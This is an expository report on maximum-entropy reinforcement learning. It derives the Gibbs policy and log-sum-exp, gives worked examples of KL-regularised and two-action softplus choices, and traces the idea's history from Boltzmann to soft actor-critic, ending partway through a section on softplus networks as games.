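# Maximum-entropy policies and soft Bellman equations: the Gibbs form of the optimal stochastic choice and its zero-temperature limit

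## Background: choosing at random on purpose

A maximum-entropy policy is a rule for choosing actions at random, in which better actions are more likely and a number called the temperature sets how random the choice is. Such policies are studied in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which agents learn from rewards what to do, and in the older theory of optimal control. In the ordinary version of these problems, the agent's goal is to collect as much reward as possible, and it never needs to randomise to do so. The maximum-entropy version adds a bonus for choosing unpredictably. This bonus changes both the best policy and its value, and there are exact formulas for both changes.

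### A single choice

Take an agent that must pick one of n actions and knows what each is worth. Write Q(a) for the value of action a. The agent may also pick by lottery, taking action a with probability p(a), where the probabilities are non-negative and sum to 1. On average the lottery earns

⟨p, Q⟩ = Σ p(a) Q(a),

with the sum running over all the actions. The standard measure of how random the lottery is, its entropy, is

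H(p) = −Σ p(a) log p(a),

with natural logarithms and with 0 log 0 counting as 0. A sure choice has entropy 0. A fair coin has log 2, about 0.693, and a coin that lands heads nine times in ten only 0.325. A uniform choice among four actions has log 4, about 1.386, which is exactly the entropy of two fair coin tosses. No lottery over n actions has more entropy than log n, and only the uniform one has that much.

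The Kullback-Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, measures how far one lottery p departs from another, q:

KL(p‖q) = Σ p(a) log( p(a)/q(a) ).

The divergence KL(p‖q) is zero when p and q are equal and positive otherwise, and it is infinite if p gives any probability to an action that has probability zero under q. The order of the arguments matters, so the divergence is 0.368 when p is the nine-in-ten coin and q is the fair coin, but 0.511 when they are swapped. When q is uniform, KL(p‖q) equals log n − H(p), so a penalty for departing from the uniform lottery is the same as a bonus for entropy, up to a constant.

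In *Linearly-solvable Markov decision problems* (2006), Todorov interprets the KL divergence as an expected penalty for control. Left alone, a system moves at random according to q. A controller who makes it move according to p instead incurs a penalty of log(p/q) for each outcome, which is negative when the outcome is less likely under p than under q. The KL divergence is the average of this penalty under p.

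### Many choices in a row

Most decisions change the situation in which the next one is made. The usual model of this is a Markov decision process, which has a set of states, a set of actions, a reward R(s, a) for taking action a in state s, and transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a) for the next state s′. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on earlier ones.

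The last quantity to define is the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1. A reward t steps in the future is multiplied by γᵗ. *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference* (Levine, 2018) instead builds the discount into the transitions by ending the process with probability 1 − γ after every action. With γ = 0.9, the agent then acts ten times on average.

A policy π gives, in each state s, a probability π(a | s) for each action. Its value V^π(s) is the expected discounted sum of rewards for an agent that starts in s and follows π. Its action value Q^π(s, a) is the same sum for an agent that takes action a first and follows π afterwards. Each determines the other:

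Q^π(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V^π(s′),

V^π(s) = Σ π(a | s) Q^π(s, a),

where the first sum runs over next states and the second over actions. The best achievable value, V*, satisfies the Bellman optimality equation:

V*(s) = max over a of [ R(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V*(s′) ].

A state's value is the highest sum of immediate reward and discounted future value that any available action can give. This equation is called "hard" to distinguish it from the "soft" one, which replaces the maximum with a smooth function.

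For example, suppose a machine pays 1 each time the agent stays, or 8 once if the agent cashes out and ends the game. With γ = 0.9, the Bellman equation is V = max(1 + 0.9V, 8). Its solution is V = 10, so the agent always stays.

### Why the hard maximum needs no lottery

For any lottery p over actions, ⟨p, Q⟩ is an average of action values, so it cannot exceed the largest of them, and the agent does at least as well by taking the best action for sure. The same argument works in every state of a Markov decision process. Once the agent knows V*, it loses nothing by always taking one action that attains the maximum in that state. Haarnoja, Tang and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with Deep Energy-Based Policies*, add the condition that the agent observes the full state. An agent that cannot tell two states apart may do better by randomizing.

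Choosing at random between actions is harmless only when they are tied for best. In that case, every mixture of them is also optimal, and the Bellman equation gives no reason to prefer one mixture to another.

The optimal choice is also unstable near a tie. In the machine example, the agent stays with probability 1 if the prize for cashing out is below 10. At exactly 10 it is indifferent, and at 10.01 it cashes out at once, so the probability of staying jumps from 1 to 0. The value, however, changes continuously. It stays at 10 until the prize reaches 10 and then rises with the prize, so its graph has a corner there.

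A tiny error can therefore reverse the policy of an agent that only has estimates of the values. With a prize of 10.01, the agent loses only 0.01 units of reward by making this mistake. The greedy policy is a bigger problem for algorithms that improve a policy by following gradients, because its gradient with respect to the action values is zero everywhere except at ties, where it is undefined.

### Paying for randomness

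The modified problem is to choose p so as to maximise

⟨p, Q⟩ + τ H(p),

where the temperature τ > 0 sets the price of entropy in units of reward. Suppose two actions are worth 1 and 0. Four lotteries then score as follows.

| Probability of the better action | Expected value | Entropy | Score at τ = 1 | Score at τ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.325 | 1.225 | 0.933 |
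| 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.562 | 1.312 | 0.806 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.693 | 1.193 | 0.569 |

At τ = 1, the agent scores higher by giving up a quarter of its expected reward for more entropy. At τ = 0.1, the deterministic choice scores higher than the other three. The best of all possible lotteries gives each action a probability proportional to exp(Q(a)/τ). This is the Gibbs policy, and its score is the log-sum-exp of the action values.

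The best lottery depends only on the size of the rewards relative to the temperature τ. Multiplying every reward and the temperature by ten leaves it unchanged. Levine therefore omits the temperature from the basic model and recovers the ordinary problem by letting the rewards grow without bound.

Over many steps the agent maximises the expected value of

Σ γᵗ [ R(Sₜ, Aₜ) + τ H(π(· | Sₜ)) ],

where Sₜ and Aₜ are the state and action at step t. The bonus accrues in every state the agent visits, so it has a reason to steer towards states that leave it several good options. That sets the objective apart from an older habit in reinforcement learning, Boltzmann exploration, in which the agent randomises at the current step and takes no account of the entropy available later.

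*Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) illustrates the difference with a road map in which three equally good routes lead from A to B. One route leaves at the first fork, and the other two share a road until a second fork. A driver who randomises at each fork according to the ordinary cost of the best route ahead takes either branch with equal probability, and so follows the three routes with probabilities of 50, 25 and 25 per cent. Under the maximum-entropy model, each route has a probability of one third, so two drivers in three take the shared road at the first fork because two of the three routes use it.

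### Reasons for the bonus

The most common reason for choosing at random is exploration. An agent that does not yet know the action values has to try actions that look inferior, which a deterministic policy never does. Designers of learning algorithms usually add noise by hand, but the entropy bonus makes randomness part of the objective. Haarnoja and colleagues add that a policy trained this way tends to learn all the good ways of doing a task, whereas an ordinary policy settles on one. A robot could first learn various ways of moving forward and later specialise in running or bounding. They also expect such a robot to recover better when pushed off course, because it has other methods to fall back on.

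The entropy bonus also has mathematical benefits. Belomestny, Naumov and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning*, list numerical stability and smoother policies among its advantages. With the bonus, a small change in the action values changes the probabilities only slightly, so they no longer jump when actions tie.

The optimal policy for a given reward function also becomes unique. If two different lotteries were both optimal, an even mixture of them would have the average of their expected values but more than the average of their entropies, so it would beat both. Many reward functions can still share the same optimal policy, as Belomestny and colleagues stress.

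The remaining reason is to model people's behaviour. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from observed behaviour, such as a driver's preferences from the routes the driver takes. The hard maximum works poorly here because a reward of zero everywhere makes any behaviour optimal, and real drivers are so inconsistent that there may be no informative reward function that makes all their trips optimal. Ziebart and colleagues assumed instead that a route becomes exponentially more likely as its reward rises, which allows for mistakes but makes those that lose a lot of reward rare.

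They fitted the model to more than 100,000 miles of driving by 25 taxi drivers around Pittsburgh, on a network of over 300,000 road segments. On 7,403 trips held back for testing, the model's most likely route matched 78.8 per cent of the driver's route by distance. The figure was 77.3 per cent for a model that randomises at each fork and 72.4 per cent for predicting the fastest route.

### Where the idea came from

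The exponential formula is much older than reinforcement learning. Ludwig Boltzmann found it in 1868 while studying gases in thermal equilibrium. In the general form J. Willard Gibbs gave it in 1902, a system at a given temperature occupies a state with probability proportional to exp(−energy/temperature), in suitable units. Researchers who study human choice call the same formula the logit. According to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *The Scientific Contributions of James Heckman and Daniel McFadden* (2000), psychologists such as Duncan Luce (1959) treated choice itself as random, while the economist Daniel McFadden (1974) treated it as deterministic and attributed the randomness to factors the analyst cannot observe.

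Control theorists took up the idea in the 2000s. In *Path integrals and symmetry breaking for optimal control theory*, Kappen (2005) showed that a logarithmic transformation makes the Bellman equation linear for one class of noisy systems in continuous time, with the cost of a path in the role of energy. Todorov obtained a linear equation for discrete states by penalizing the controller with a KL divergence. Ziebart's inverse method followed in 2008, and in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Gleave and Toyer (2022) call its successor the most popular formulation of inverse reinforcement learning. In 2017 Haarnoja and colleagues extended the soft Bellman equation to neural networks and continuous actions with soft Q-learning. Soft actor-critic came out in 2018. It trains a separate network to choose the actions, and a later version tunes its own temperature.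 In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning*, Bista (2026) counts it among the major families of deep reinforcement learning.

### Signs and symbols

Conventions differ across the field because it has several origins. In this report, the agent maximises reward, and energy means minus value, so a good action has low energy. Kappen and Todorov minimise costs, so their value functions have the opposite sign. The temperature is always τ here, but Haarnoja and colleagues write it as α, and Belomestny and colleagues as λ. In the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' account of the logit, the parameter σ that multiplies the utilities is an inverse temperature, 1/τ, so the deterministic limit is reached as σ goes to infinity, not zero. V* and Q* are the values for the hard problem, which has no entropy bonus. A subscript τ, as in V_τ and Q_τ, marks values that include the bonus. Q_τ(s, a) includes the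 bonuses for later steps but not for the current step, because the agent has already chosen a.

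## One choice among several actions: the Gibbs policy and log-sum-exp

With n actions, the lotteries open to the agent form the probability simplex, the set of vectors with non-negative entries that sum to 1. For three actions the simplex is a triangle. Its corners are the sure choices, and each edge holds the lotteries that leave one action out. The agent wants the point of the simplex at which

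⟨p, Q⟩ + τH(p)

is highest. There are two good ways to find it. The first uses ordinary calculus. The second uses an identity that also gives the cost of choosing any other lottery. As a running example, take three actions worth 1, 0.8 and 0, and a temperature of 0.5.

### Solving with a Lagrange multiplier

The objective is strictly concave because each term −p log p has second derivative −1/p and the expected value is linear. Any stationary point inside the simplex is therefore the best lottery.

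The best lottery gives every action positive probability, so it never lies on the edge of the simplex. The slope of −p log p is −log p − 1, which grows without limit as p falls to zero. Moving a little probability to an unused action therefore raises entropy at an unlimited rate, while the expected value falls at a fixed rate. *Differentiable Knapsack and Top-k Operators via Dynamic Programming* (2026) uses this argument for two actions to show that the solution is strictly interior.

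In the example, suppose the agent ignores the third action and splits its probability between the other two as well as it can, 0.599 to 0.401. Its score is 1.2565. If it then moves one per cent of each probability to the third action, which has value zero, it loses one per cent of its score, or 0.0126. But the uncertainty over whether the third action comes up adds 0.0560 of entropy. At this temperature that adds 0.0280 to the score, more than twice the loss.

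Only the constraint that the probabilities sum to 1 remains. With a multiplier μ for that constraint, the derivative with respect to p(a) vanishes when

Q(a) − τ log p(a) − τ − μ = 0.

So p(a) equals exp(Q(a)/τ) times a factor that is the same for every action. The sum of the probabilities fixes that factor, and the solution is the Gibbs policy,

p*(a) = exp(Q(a)/τ) / Z, where Z = Σ exp(Q(b)/τ).

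*On the Properties of the Softmax Function with Application in Game Theory* (Gao and Pavel, 2017) derives the same formula from the Karush-Kuhn-Tucker conditions, which extend Lagrange's method to inequality constraints.

The surprise of an action a is −log p(a), and entropy is the average surprise. The stationarity condition means that, at the optimum, an action's value plus τ times its surprise equals τ log Z for every action. An action with a lower value must therefore have a higher surprise, which means a lower probability.

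| Action value Q | exp(Q/τ) | Probability | τ × surprise | Q + τ × surprise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.389 | 0.554 | 0.2955 | 1.2955 |
| 0.8 | 4.953 | 0.371 | 0.4955 | 1.2955 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.075 | 1.2955 | 1.2955 |

Since every action has the same total, so does their average, and the best achievable score is

lse(Q) = τ log Σ exp(Q(a)/τ),

the log-sum-exp of the action values. For two actions it reduces to the smaller value plus a softplus of the difference. In the example, the expected value is 0.8508 and the entropy is 0.8893. Half the entropy is 0.4447, and the two parts add up to 1.2955. The formula gives the same number directly, as 0.5 × log 13.342.

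### The identity, and the price of any other policy

Once the Gibbs policy is on the table, proving it optimal takes no calculus. Taking logarithms in its definition gives Q(a) = τ log Z + τ log p*(a). Substituting this for Q(a) in the objective gives, for any lottery p,

⟨p, Q⟩ + τH(p) = τ log Z + τ Σ p(a) log p*(a) − τ Σ p(a) log p(a)

= τ log Z − τ KL(p‖p*).

The term τ log Z does not depend on p. The divergence is zero when p = p* and positive otherwise, so p* is the only maximiser and τ log Z is the maximum.

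The proof depends only on the KL divergence being nonnegative, which follows from log x ≤ x − 1, with equality only at x = 1. Setting x = q(a)/p(a) and averaging over p gives −KL(p‖q) ≤ Σ q(a) − Σ p(a), where both sums run over the actions with p(a) > 0. The right-hand side is at most zero.

Physicists call this result the Gibbs variational principle, as do Akbaş, Saldı and colleagues (2026) in *Entropy-Regularized Mean-Field Games with Average-Reward Criterion*. In the theory of large deviations, which studies the probabilities of rare events, it is the Donsker-Varadhan formula. Richemond and Maginnis (2017), in *A Short Variational Proof of Equivalence*, prove a more general form that also covers continuous actions, with integrals in place of sums, though their printed version lacks the factor τ in front of the logarithm. Nachum, Norouzi and colleagues (2017), in *Bridging the Gap Between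 Value and Policy Based Reinforcement Learning*, justify the optimal policy in the same way, by noting that the regularised objective is a scaled and shifted KL divergence.

The Lagrange argument gives only the best policy, while the identity also shows that any policy p falls short of the best score by exactly τ KL(p‖p*). Here are some other policies in the example.

| Policy | Expected value | Entropy | Score | Shortfall |
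|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gibbs policy for τ = 0.5 | 0.851 | 0.889 | 1.2955 | 0 |
| Gibbs policy for τ = 0.25 | 0.926 | 0.678 | 1.2655 | 0.030 |
| Best lottery without the third action | 0.920 | 0.674 | 1.2565 | 0.039 |
| Uniform lottery | 0.600 | 1.099 | 1.1493 | 0.146 |
| First action for sure | 1.000 | 0 | 1.0000 | 0.295 |

An agent that halves the temperature by mistake loses only about 2 per cent of its score. Near the optimum, the divergence grows with the square of the error in the policy, so small errors lower the score only slightly.

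The order of the arguments matters here too. KL(p‖p*) is an average under p, so a policy that drops an action falls short of the optimal objective by a finite amount. Always taking action a lowers the objective by −τ log p*(a) from its optimum, and never taking it lowers the objective by at least −τ log(1 − p*(a)). With the arguments swapped, the divergence would be infinite for any policy that dropped an action.

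### Log-sum-exp as a conjugate

The passage from entropy to log-sum-exp is an instance of a general operation in convex analysis. For a penalty f on lotteries, the Legendre-Fenchel conjugate is the function

f*(Q) = max over p of [ ⟨p, Q⟩ − f(p) ],

which is the most the agent can earn, net of the penalty, when the action values are Q. Sinha, Geist and Mahajan (2025), in *Convergence of regularized agent-state-based Q-learning in POMDPs*, introduce regularised decision problems this way, because the same definition covers any strongly convex penalty.

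Let f(p) = τ Σ p(a) log p(a), which is τ times the negative entropy, on the simplex, and let f be infinite elsewhere. Its conjugate is log-sum-exp. *ReLU and Softplus Neural Nets as Zero-Sum Turn-Based Games* (Gaubert and Vlassopoulos, 2025) adds the physical interpretation. If each action has energy −Q(a), then log-sum-exp is minus the free energy, which is the average energy minus the temperature times the entropy, so an agent that maximises its score minimises free energy.

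Two facts follow at once. For a fixed lottery p, the expression in brackets is a linear function of Q plus a constant, and a maximum of such functions is convex, so log-sum-exp is convex. Also, no lottery can beat the maximum, so

lse(Q) ≥ ⟨p, Q⟩ + τH(p)

for every p and every Q. This is the Fenchel-Young inequality, and the identity in the previous subsection measures the gap between its two sides.

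Conjugating a second time recovers the entropy. For a fixed lottery p, we now choose Q to maximize ⟨p, Q⟩ − lse(Q). By the identity, this quantity equals −τH(p) − τ KL(p‖p*), where p* is the Gibbs policy for Q, so it is at most −τH(p). If every probability in p is positive, setting Q(a) = τ log p(a) makes p the Gibbs policy and reaches the bound. If p gives some actions zero probability, the quantity approaches the bound as the values of those actions go to minus infinity, but never reaches it.

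The second conjugate is infinite outside the simplex. For instance, if the entries of p sum to more than 1, raising every action value by c > 0 raises ⟨p, Q⟩ by more than c but lse(Q) by only c, so the difference ⟨p, Q⟩ − lse(Q) grows without bound as c increases. The second conjugate therefore also recovers the constraint that p must be a lottery.

*Lectures on optimization* (2026) explains that conjugating a penalty twice gives the largest convex, lower semicontinuous function that lies nowhere above it, which is not always the penalty itself. Negative entropy already has both properties, so conjugating it twice leaves it unchanged. Log-sum-exp and entropy therefore determine each other, and the entropy of a lottery is the optimal value of an optimisation over action values, which allows an adversarial reading of the entropy bonus.

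### Slope and curvature

Differentiating log-sum-exp gives back the policy:

∂ lse(Q) / ∂Q(a) = exp(Q(a)/τ) / Z = p*(a).

This also follows from the policy being optimal. If action a becomes slightly more valuable, an agent that keeps its old policy gains in proportion to how often it takes a. Adjusting the policy adds almost nothing more, because small changes around an optimum barely affect the score. In the example, the third action has probability 0.075, so raising its value from 0 to 0.1 should add about 0.0075 to the score. The true increase is 0.0082, because the agent also takes the action more often as its value rises.

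The second derivatives describe that adjustment. Since log p*(a) = (Q(a) − lse(Q))/τ,

∂p*(a) / ∂Q(b) = p*(a) [1 − p*(a)] / τ if b = a, and −p*(a) p*(b) / τ otherwise.

These derivatives make up the Hessian of log-sum-exp. Akbaş and colleagues point out that this Hessian is the covariance matrix, divided by τ, of the random vector with a 1 in the place of the agent's chosen action and zeros elsewhere.

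When the value of one action rises, its probability increases, and the other actions lose probability in proportion to their current probabilities. In the example, raising the value of the first action by 0.01 raises its probability by about 0.0049, of which 0.0041 comes from the second action and 0.0008 from the third. The odds between the second and third actions stay the same, because they depend only on the difference between their values.

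The covariance form also shows that when the action values move in the direction v, the curvature of log-sum-exp is the variance of v(A) divided by τ, where A is an action drawn from the Gibbs policy. A variance is never negative, which proves convexity again. The variance is zero only if v is the same for every action, so log-sum-exp is curved in every other direction. Gao and Pavel likewise note that log-sum-exp is not strictly convex, because it rises in a straight line when all the action values rise by the same amount.

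### Why the penalty removes the jumps

The curvature of the entropy penalty keeps the best choice from jumping when actions are nearly tied. Let d = Σ |p(a) − p′(a)| be the total absolute difference between two lotteries p and p′. By Pinsker's inequality, KL(p‖p′) is at least d²/2. If p′ is optimal, an agent that plays p instead loses τ KL(p‖p′), which is at least τd²/2. This is what it means for the penalty to be strongly convex with parameter τ.

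Now let every action value change by at most ε, so that the best lottery moves from p to p′, a distance d away. Under the old values p beat p′ by at least τd²/2, and under the new values p′ beats p by at least τd²/2. The comparison has therefore swung by at least τd². But a change of at most ε in each action value can alter the difference in expected value between the two lotteries by at most εd, and the change does not affect their entropies. So τd² ≤ εd, which gives

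d ≤ ε/τ.

For any fixed τ > 0, the best policy changes by at most a constant multiple of the change in the values. This policy is the gradient of log-sum-exp, so the gradient is continuous and log-sum-exp is smooth even where the maximum has a corner. At τ = 0 the bound no longer holds, and the best policy can jump.

The argument used no property of entropy except strong convexity, so it also works for other strongly convex penalties. The converse holds too. *Online Learning* (2019) proves that a closed convex function is strongly convex with parameter λ exactly when the gradient of its conjugate is Lipschitz with constant 1/λ, meaning that the gradient changes by at most 1/λ times the change in its argument. The two conditions use different measures of distance. For the entropy, *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (2024) pairs the sum of absolute differences between lotteries with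 the largest absolute difference between action values, as in the argument above.

Published Lipschitz constants for the Gibbs policy differ, even when the same norm measures the changes in action values and action probabilities. Many papers use 1/τ, often citing Gao and Pavel, who proved that bound for the Euclidean norm. Nair (2025), in *Softmax is 1/2-Lipschitz*, proves that 1/(2τ) is enough for every ℓp norm, including the Euclidean norm, and that no smaller constant works, which rules out the 1/(4τ) claimed in earlier work.

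The bound d ≤ ε/τ is consistent with Nair's result and also cannot be improved. With two actions of equal value, raising one value by a small ε and lowering the other by ε changes each probability by about ε/(2τ). The largest single change is therefore about half of ε/τ, while the two changes add up to about ε/τ. At τ = 0.5, if an agent's value estimates are all within 0.01 of the truth, each of its probabilities is also within 0.01 of the correct one.

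### How far log-sum-exp lies above the maximum

Let m be the largest action value. The sum Z contains exp(m/τ), and none of its n terms is larger, so

exp(m/τ) ≤ Z ≤ n exp(m/τ).

Taking logarithms and multiplying by τ gives

max Q ≤ lse(Q) ≤ max Q + τ log n.

The same bounds follow from the agent's problem. Taking the best action for sure scores m, and no lottery has an expected value above m or an entropy above log n. The upper bound is exact only when all the actions are tied. In the example, the score is 1.2955 and the bounds are 1 and 1.549. For a fixed number of actions, the gap between them shrinks to zero as τ falls to zero.

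Most of the τ log n gap is unavoidable, even with a bonus other than entropy, if the resulting function must be as smooth as log-sum-exp. *An Elementary Proof of the Near Optimality of LogSumExp Smoothing* (2025) shows that no equally smooth function can shrink the gap by more than a small constant factor. Smoothness here is measured relative to the largest change in any action value. The paper also constructs functions that do strictly better than log-sum-exp, which is therefore nearly but not exactly optimal.

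Log-sum-exp also keeps two useful properties of the maximum. It is monotone, because if no action value falls, then no lottery's score falls, and neither does the best score. It is also shift-equivariant, so adding c to every action value adds c to lse(Q). The policy stays the same, since every lottery's score rises by the same amount. *Twice Regularized Markov Decision Processes* (Derman, Men and colleagues, 2023) lists both properties for any strongly convex penalty on the simplex.

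Together they limit how errors spread. If two sets of action values differ by at most ε, then Q ≤ Q′ + ε for every action, so lse(Q) ≤ lse(Q′) + ε. Exchanging Q and Q′ gives the reverse bound, and hence

|lse(Q) − lse(Q′)| ≤ max |Q(a) − Q′(a)|.

This bound does not depend on the temperature. A low temperature can make the policy very sensitive to errors in the action values, but the soft value is never more sensitive to them than the ordinary maximum.

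Shift-equivariance also lets programs avoid numerical overflow. In standard double precision, exp(x) overflows once x exceeds about 709, which happens easily when τ is small. Programs therefore subtract the largest action value, compute the log-sum-exp of the differences, and add the largest value back.

### Grouping and duplicating actions

An agent can evaluate its options in groups without changing the result. In the example, combining the values of the first two actions with log-sum-exp gives 1.2565. Combining that number with the value of the third action in the same way gives 1.2955, the same as combining all three at once. *Differentiable Dynamic Programming for Structured Prediction and Attention* (2018) calls this property associativity and notes that it makes log-sum-exp well suited to dynamic programming, which solves a problem by combining the values of smaller parts.

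Grouping also explains why the driver in Ziebart and colleagues' road map takes the shared road two times in three. That road leads to two equally good routes, so its value is that of a single route plus τ log 2. The added term doubles exp(Q/τ), which raises the odds of taking the shared road from 1:1 to 2:1.

The downside is that the value depends on how the designer lists the actions. Suppose the third action in the example appears twice under different names. The agent can do nothing new, yet the value rises from 1.2955 to 1.3316, and the total probability of taking the third action under either name rises from 0.075 to 0.139. This may be what the modeller wants for routes on a map, but elsewhere it can be an accident of labelling, which a reference policy can correct.

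### Departing from a reference policy

Instead of rewarding entropy, the designer can penalise the agent for departing from a fixed lottery π_ref. The agent then maximises

⟨p, Q⟩ − τ KL(p‖π_ref).

Writing out the divergence turns this into the problem already solved, because the objective equals

⟨p, Q + τ log π_ref⟩ + τH(p).

The penalty acts like an entropy bonus together with a handicap of τ log π_ref(a) on each action. Putting the adjusted values into the Gibbs formula gives

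p*(a) = π_ref(a) exp(Q(a)/τ) / Σ π_ref(b) exp(Q(b)/τ),

and the best score is τ log Σ π_ref(a) exp(Q(a)/τ). The identity carries over too, so any other policy still falls short by τ KL(p‖p*). An action with reference probability zero has an infinite handicap, and the agent never takes it however valuable it is. All other actions keep positive probability. If a designer lists an action twice and splits its reference probability between the two copies, neither the score nor the total probability of that action changes.

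Suppose the reference policy in the example strongly favours the worthless action, with probabilities 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8. The best policy is then 0.363, 0.243 and 0.393. The third action is still the most likely, but its probability has roughly halved, and the expected value has risen from 0.18 to 0.558. The divergence is 0.406, so the penalty is 0.203 and the score is 0.355.

A uniform reference policy gives every action the same handicap, −τ log n. The policy is then the ordinary Gibbs policy, and the score is the log-mean-exp,

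τ log( (1/n) Σ exp(Q(a)/τ) ) = lse(Q) − τ log n.

Log-mean-exp lies at or below the maximum action value, whereas log-sum-exp lies at or above it. Log-mean-exp is never below the average action value, because the agent can always choose uniformly at random without penalty. In the example it is 0.746, between the average of 0.6 and the maximum of 1. Both formulas correspond to the same policy, so a reader comparing values from two papers needs to check which formula each paper uses.

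The identity also limits how much expected value an agent can gain by departing from its reference policy. Richemond and Maginnis derive a bound of this kind to measure how far a policy can be from optimal. Suppose the action values span a range R and the agent's policy has divergence D from the reference. Since no policy can beat the best score, the expected value of the agent's policy is at most

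τD + τ log Σ π_ref(a) exp(Q(a)/τ)

for every τ > 0. A standard result called Hoeffding's lemma says that the second term exceeds the expected value under the reference policy by at most R²/(8τ). The gain is therefore at most τD + R²/(8τ), and choosing the τ that makes this smallest gives a limit of R√(D/2). In the example with the unhelpful reference, R is 1 and D is 0.406, so the limit is 0.451, and the actual gain is 0.378. Because of the square root, doubling the possible gain takes four times the divergence.

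## Two actions: the logistic policy and softplus

With two actions, a policy is a single number, the probability p of taking the first one. The best p depends only on the action gap, Δ = Q(first) − Q(second). Dividing the top and bottom of the Gibbs formula by exp(Q(first)/τ) gives

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−Δ/τ)),

which is the logistic function of Δ/τ. The odds of the first action, p/(1 − p), equal exp(Δ/τ), so every extra τ of gap multiplies them by e, about 2.72. The odds reach nine to one at a gap of about 2.2τ.

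Log-sum-exp simplifies in the same way. By shift-equivariance, Q(second) comes out of the formula and leaves

lse(Q) = Q(second) + τ log(1 + exp(Δ/τ)).

The last term is the softplus of the gap, written softplus(Δ) below. It is the agent's gain, including the entropy bonus, from having the first action available as well as the second. Swapping the labels of the two actions doesn't change the soft value, so softplus(Δ) = Δ + softplus(−Δ).

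### Softplus and binary entropy

The entropy of a choice between two actions is the binary entropy,

h(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p).

Apart from the constant Q(second), the agent's objective is pΔ + τh(p), so

softplus(Δ) = max over p in [0, 1] of [ pΔ + τh(p) ].

Softplus is therefore the conjugate of −τh, a special case of the duality between log-sum-exp and entropy. Without the bonus, the maximum is max(Δ, 0), the rectified linear unit (ReLU). *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* constructs softplus from ReLU by first taking ReLU's conjugate, which is zero on the interval from 0 to 1 and infinite elsewhere. Adding the negative binary entropy to it and conjugating again gives softplus.

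Differentiating softplus gives exp(Δ/τ) / (1 + exp(Δ/τ)), which is the choice probability p. This makes the reverse conjugate easy to find:

−τh(p) = max over Δ of [ pΔ − softplus(Δ) ].

The maximum occurs where the slope of softplus equals p, at the gap Δ = τ log(p/(1 − p)). For p = 0.9 and τ = 1, that gap is 2.197 and its softplus is log 10, or 2.303. The bracketed expression is then 0.9 × 2.197 − 2.303 = −0.325, which is minus the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability 0.9.

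The curvature of softplus is p(1 − p)/τ, which is largest at a tie, where it equals 1/(4τ). The slope p rises from 0 to 1 at any temperature, but a lower temperature makes it rise over a narrower range of gaps. It goes from 0.1 to 0.9 as the gap goes from −2.2τ to 2.2τ. At τ = 0.1, the curvature is 2.5 at a tie but only 0.00045 at a gap of 1, so a small error in the values hardly affects the policy at that gap.

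### The excess over the hard maximum

Softplus lies above max(Δ, 0) by

τ log(1 + exp(−|Δ|/τ)).

For negative Δ the excess is softplus, and the positive case follows by swapping the two actions. The excess is τ log 2 at a tie and shrinks roughly exponentially as the gap widens. *Softplus and Neural Architectures for Enhanced Negative Binomial INGARCH Modeling* (2025) gives the same bound for a statistical model of counts and credits softplus to Dugas and colleagues (2000).

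The excess is the entropy bonus minus the expected value given up. If the agent takes the worse action with probability r, the bonus is τh(r) and the loss is r|Δ|. For a gap of 1, with the second action worth 0, the amounts are as follows.

| τ | Probability of the first action | Value | Entropy bonus | Value given up | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.731 | 1.3133 | 0.5822 | 0.2689 | 0.3133 |
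| 0.5 | 0.881 | 1.0635 | 0.1827 | 0.1192 | 0.0635 |
| 0.1 | 0.99995 | 1.0000045 | 0.0000499 | 0.0000454 | 0.0000045 |

At τ = 1 the loss of expected value cancels 46 per cent of the entropy bonus, and at τ = 0.1 it cancels 91 per cent. When the two actions have equal value, the agent keeps the whole bonus. For a fixed temperature, the loss is greatest at a gap of about 1.28τ, where it is 0.28τ. It is smaller at narrower gaps because choosing the worse action loses less value, and at wider gaps because the agent rarely chooses that action.

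### Stop or continue

The standard decision between two actions is whether to stop or continue. The holder of an American put option, who may sell a share at a fixed price at any time up to a deadline, must decide when to exercise it. A bus company must decide when to replace an engine. Stopping yields a known payoff, while the value of continuing depends on later decisions.

In the ordinary solution, the possible states divide into a stopping region and a continuation region, as *Randomized Optimal Stopping Problem in Continuous time and Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2022) explains for the put option. The holder exercises on reaching the stopping region, so the probability of stopping is always 0 or 1. *An Entropy Regularized BSDE Approach to Bermudan Options and Games* (2025), which also covers options that the holder can exercise only on certain dates, follows a line of work that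 replaces this 0-or-1 rule with a probability of stopping. The approach extends to continuous time.

With an entropy bonus, the probability of stopping is the logistic function of the stopping payoff minus the value of continuing, divided by τ, so the policy changes gradually across the boundary between the two regions. For the machine from the background section, suppose the agent chooses once between cashing out and staying for good, which is worth 10. When the prize rises from 9.99 to 10.01, the hard policy switches from staying to cashing out, but at τ = 0.5 the probability of cashing out only rises from 0.495 to 0.505.

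Other problems break down into a series of such choices. *Differentiable Knapsack and Top-k Operators via Dynamic Programming* treats packing a bag with limited capacity as deciding whether to take or skip each item in turn. If an item fits, taking it adds its value but leaves less room for the remaining items. The method smooths the maximum over the two options at each step, and the resulting value of the whole bag is convex in the item values.

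### A softplus network as a game

A neuron in an artificial neural network computes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a constant called the bias, and applies an activation function to the total x. With softplus, the output is τ log(1 + exp(x/τ)). Gaubert and Vlassopoulos interpret this as the value of a stop-or-continue choice with an entropy bonus, where stopping is worth 0 and continuing is worth x.

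They show that a network of such neurons computes the value of a game. Each neuron's inputs are the outputs of others, so the value of continuing should be an average over later choices. The weights cannot be used directly as the probabilities in that average, because they may be negative and need not sum to 1. The construction handles their size and sign separately.

Let γ be the sum of the absolute values of a neuron's weights. A player who continues collects the neuron's bias, then moves to neuron j in the preceding layer with probability |Wⱼ|/γ. Everything the player collects afterwards is multiplied by γ, which acts as a discount factor but may exceed 1.

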